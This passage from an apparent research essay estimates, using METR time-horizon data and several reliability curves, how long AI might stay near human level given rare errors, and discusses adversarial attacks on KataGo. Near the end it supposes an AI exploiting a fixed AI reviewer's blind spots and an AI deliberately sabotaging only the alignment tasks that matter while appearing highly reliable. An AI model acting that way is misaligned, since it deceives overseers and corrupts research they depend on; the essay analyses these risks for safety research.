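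The 1.9 figure also has weaknesses. It is based on Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities, and Naam complains that the company made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, but compute is only one input.

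Anthropic's results are compatible with the short horizons at OpenAI and Google. An assistant that fails at one job in five can still save a researcher a lot of time if she chooses the jobs and can quickly tell when one has gone wrong. The system's reliability then depends partly on her judgement, as Waymo's depends partly on remote workers. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more without this help.

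## How long a human-level period the errors would produce

If an AI completes half of all one-hour tasks today, and its METR time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, we can roughly estimate when it will complete 99% of them. The argument from rare errors works only if that wait lasts for years and AI is human-level during it (premise 4).

### From half-lives to months

The simplest conversion comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An AI with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This pattern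 could arise because long tasks contain many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole task.

In this model, the horizon at a success rate p is

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's figures were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon should be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon 1/693.

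Each time the half-life doubles, the success rate at a given task length becomes the square root of what it was. An AI that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 71% after one doubling, 84% after two and 92% after three. It would reach 99% after 6.1 doublings and 99.9% after 9.4.

When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, AI reaches a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length 43 months after it reaches 50%, and it reaches 99.9% after 66 months. Horizons have grown faster since then. If they double every four months, the gaps are 24 and 38 months.

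Beyond 99%, each nine takes the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's march of nines. At seven months per doubling, a nine takes 23 months, within the 1.7 to 2.5 years that his account of Tesla implies. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two figures come from different tasks and kinds of progress.

### Other curves through the same data

In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which determines how the risk of failure per minute changes during a task. The risk stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the risk falls, so an AI that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found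 values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

A lower k makes very high reliability harder to reach because more of the risk comes at the start of a task, so shortening the task removes less of it. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 1,160 times as long as the 99% horizon.

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. On a logistic curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success at a given task length by a fixed amount. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for its original set of models that is equivalent to a factor of 1.8. At that rate, raising the odds of success from even to 99 to 1 takes 7.7 doublings.

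One can also draw the curve through a single model's two measured horizons. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly five hours at 50% success and just under half an hour at 80%. That wide gap implies a shallow curve and a long wait. Claude Mythos Preview's figures, at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%, imply a steeper curve.

The table shows how many months pass between completing 50% of tasks of some length and completing 99% or 99.9% of them.

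| Curve | 99%, doubling every 4 months | 99%, every 7 months | 99.9%, every 4 months | 99.9%, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 24 | 43 | 38 | 66 |
| Logistic, Mythos Preview | 27 | 46 | 40 | 70 |
| Logistic, METR's average slope | 31 | 54 | 46 | 81 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 41 | 71 | 63 | 110 |
| Logistic, Opus 4.5 | 45 | 79 | 68 | 119 |

The Mythos row gives a minimum, because METR could not tell how far above 16 hours the 50% horizon was. If the horizon was 20 hours, the figure rises from 27 months to 31.

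The difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview may be mostly noise. Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each AI its own slope, with a version that gives them all the same slope. The shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. This is a reason to trust the row that uses METR's average slope more than the rows for single models.

The length of the period also depends on the choice of curve. According to METR's research note on modelling assumptions (2026), a model's results on very easy tasks strongly affect the logistic fit and tend to make it too shallow. Other reasonable fits lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its period would shrink from 45 months to 24.

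All these curves extend far beyond the measurements, which stop at 80%. Ord reports that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic's value, a difference equal to 17 months of progress at the faster pace, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The same method can go badly wrong when applied to people. Hamilton's k was about 0.37 for METR's human testers, who succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. Extending their curve gives a skilled programmer a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second.

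Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we cannot conclude from a horizon curve, even one with k below 1, that AI agents recover from their mistakes as they go. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant risk of failure per minute. Most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so almost all the successes at long tasks come from the easy ones. The combined curve therefore flattens as if the risk were falling.

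Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a colleague that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Zhao's own analysis, which rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, gives evidence against a falling risk for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

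If differences between tasks explain the curve, AI will gain most of its nines by learning to do tasks it now always fails. Someone who gives an AI only the kinds of work it is known to handle could then get 99% reliability much sooner than the table suggests.

### The moving range of tasks

The waits in the table apply to one task length. AI also gets better at longer tasks during these waits, so they do not show when AI would stop being human-level. With METR's average slope, an AI that has just reached 99% on one-hour tasks completes half of all tasks that take a person 200 hours, or five working weeks. With the slope for Opus 4.5, it completes half of those that take more than a year. Such an AI still fails 1% of one-hour tasks, but few people would call its overall ability human-level.

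People do not reach 99% on METR's tasks either. In the data Ord used, the testers succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and just over 20% of those that took 12 hours. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) The difference may be because people are better than AI at catching their own mistakes, or because the data mix strong testers with weak ones.

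*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than METR's testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. On that trend, AI would match people on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

Small changes in the data can shift this measure a lot, because it depends on where two nearly parallel curves cross. A later post by the same author is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a horizon of about 840,000 years. The author acknowledges that the horizons are very sensitive to the human data, but says that using stronger testers moves the estimated date of parity only from early to late 2026.

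Even if that date is a few years too early, AI could match professionals on such tasks well before it reaches 99%. From then until it reached 99%, it would be better than the professionals it was compared with.

### Three meanings of human-level

"Human-level" can mean that an AI's average output is as good as a person's. It can also mean that people can leave the AI to work unsupervised, as they would a competent colleague. Or it can mean that all copies of the AI together produce as much research as everyone in a company or field.

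Rare errors have little effect on average output. If an AI's papers are typically as good as a scientist's but one in a hundred is worthless, its average is 1% lower than the scientist's. An AI can therefore far exceed the human average while it still has a long tail of errors.

How long AI stays near the human average depends on how fast its typical ability rises and how wide a range of ability counts as human-level. Suppose the period starts when AI matches a professional on day-long tasks and ends when it matches one on month-long tasks. Task length then grows 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings, which takes 18 months at the faster pace and 31 at the slower one, without any contribution from rare errors.

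Rare errors matter most for unsupervised work. Adams made the comparison with driving in a forum post, arguing that the parts of self-driving are nearly solved but the whole system is not robust, and that fully automating research will need more nines of reliability than AI has. The waits in the table are relevant here, although the required success rate depends on how much harm a failure can do. An AI that people cannot yet leave unsupervised is below human level in this sense, like the cars that still needed a safety driver.

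Total output depends on the number of copies as well as their quality. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers runs 100,000 copies of an AI, and each copy does a fiftieth of one researcher's useful work. Together the copies do the work of 2,000 researchers. Errors can still limit their output by using up people's time. If each of the 1,000 researchers can check ten results a week and nobody uses unchecked results, the copies contribute at most 10,000 results a week, however many are running. Total output could pass the human level early in mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking, and much later in conceptual research.

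A long tail of errors therefore delays the point when people can let AI work unsupervised. Premise 4 requires the AI's average output to stay near human level until then, and the errors don't keep it there.

### Go programs that beat champions and fall for simple tricks

Go is the clearest example of this. By 2022 KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, played far better than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. They trained this program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

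The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers gave KataGo a rule against this and trained a new attacker, which found a better strategy: it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger. The new attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

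The attacker otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness.

KataGo's developer began training it on such positions in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training that used 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the old trick.

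Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had practised against, but a newly trained attacker using less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of its games. Finally, they built a program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

The defences helped somewhat. The best attacker won only 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But that is still a very poor result for KataGo, because according to Tseng and colleagues, a novice can easily learn to defend against the attack.

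By Harms's dates, Go programs had far surpassed people by around 2017. Seven years later their worst-case performance was still below an amateur's, but nobody would call those seven years a period of human-level Go. Premise 4 fails if rare blunders can persist in a system that is otherwise far above human level, whatever brings them out. This holds even though the Go blunders appear only when an opponent looks for them, and so do not show how often a research AI would blunder by accident.

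### What could shorten the period

The waits in the table assume a constant doubling time, but AI could shorten it by speeding up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips.

They describe a loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces more capable AI. Progress accelerates by itself if each gain comes back larger after a trip round the loop:

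return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that making training ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points must increase research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point.

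Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people probably overestimate the benefit and because research needs more than labour.

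The loop therefore seems too weak now, but it is getting stronger. Reaching the threshold would take roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Anthropic's staff later reported a twelvefold gain to METR, but their newer model presumably has a higher score, so this does not show that the loop has reached the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

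Even a modest acceleration shortens the waits considerably. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With METR's average slope, the wait for 99% falls from 31 months to 22.

But faster progress may not remove rare errors as quickly as it raises typical ability. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to start with narrow skills that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, while broader skills lag. AI could then pass quickly through the human range in programming and still make poor judgements about what to study.

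The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were also a small test of whether AI can find and remove its own errors. The attackers found weaknesses automatically and the defenders learned to handle each one, but new attackers still won with little compute. Go should be an easy case, since the rules are fixed and the program can play as many games as its developers' computing budget allows.

### What could lengthen the period

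The loop can also be limited by a step that AI cannot speed up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system whose computing costs are split equally between two processes. If AI makes one of them free, the whole system is only twice as efficient, and further gains must come from the other. Research may be limited in the same way if AI writes experiments in minutes but the experiments need scarce chips, or if people still have to choose which ones to run.

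*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. So far, AI working on its own has mostly found the easy improvements, which are the low-hanging apples. If the harder improvements need human ability, progress slows once the easy ones are gone. The small gains that METR's agents made on an already optimised training program fit this pattern.

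Politics could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% longer than the one before, the wait for 99% would rise from 31 months to 43.

Shortages of chips or ideas slow the growth of typical ability, which rare errors don't, so they could keep AI near the human average for longer. They are therefore better reasons than rare errors to expect a long human-level period.

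### Trusting such an AI with alignment research

An AI with a long tail of errors can help with alignment research if somebody can check its work. Suppose a project depends on 100 judgements and one mistake spoils the result. If an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. A check that catches nine out of ten mistakes achieves the same improvement immediately. Getting it from better AI would take another 15 months at the faster pace, assuming METR's average slope.

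Checks that good are realistic for code and proofs but much harder to find for conceptual questions. The Go results are a reason to be cautious about the natural alternative for those questions, which is to have a second AI review the answer. An AI trained to produce research that a fixed AI reviewer accepts would be in much the same position as the program that trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could learn to exploit the reviewer's blind spots without getting better at research, even if the reviewer is far more capable on average.

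Judging an AI by its reliability also assumes that its mistakes are accidental. An AI that wanted to undermine the research could do excellent work on almost every task and sabotage only the ones that mattered. Its success rate might be 99.9%, and even 99.99% would not be reassuring. Researchers would need evidence about its aims, or ways of working that limit the damage it can do.

If researchers could rule out deliberate sabotage, they would not need AI to stay at human level. In the 2025 exchange about takeoff, one participant gave about a 35% chance to a future in which AI systems do not plot against people until somewhat after they surpass the best experts at almost everything, and people have enough time at that stage to hand alignment research over to them. The AI doing that research would already be above human level.

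A long tail of errors could make such a handover harder. It delays when people can safely rely on AI for conceptual work, but it does not stop developers from building more capable systems. If typical ability rises quickly, alignment researchers could face dangerous systems while still having to check every step of the work AI does to help them.
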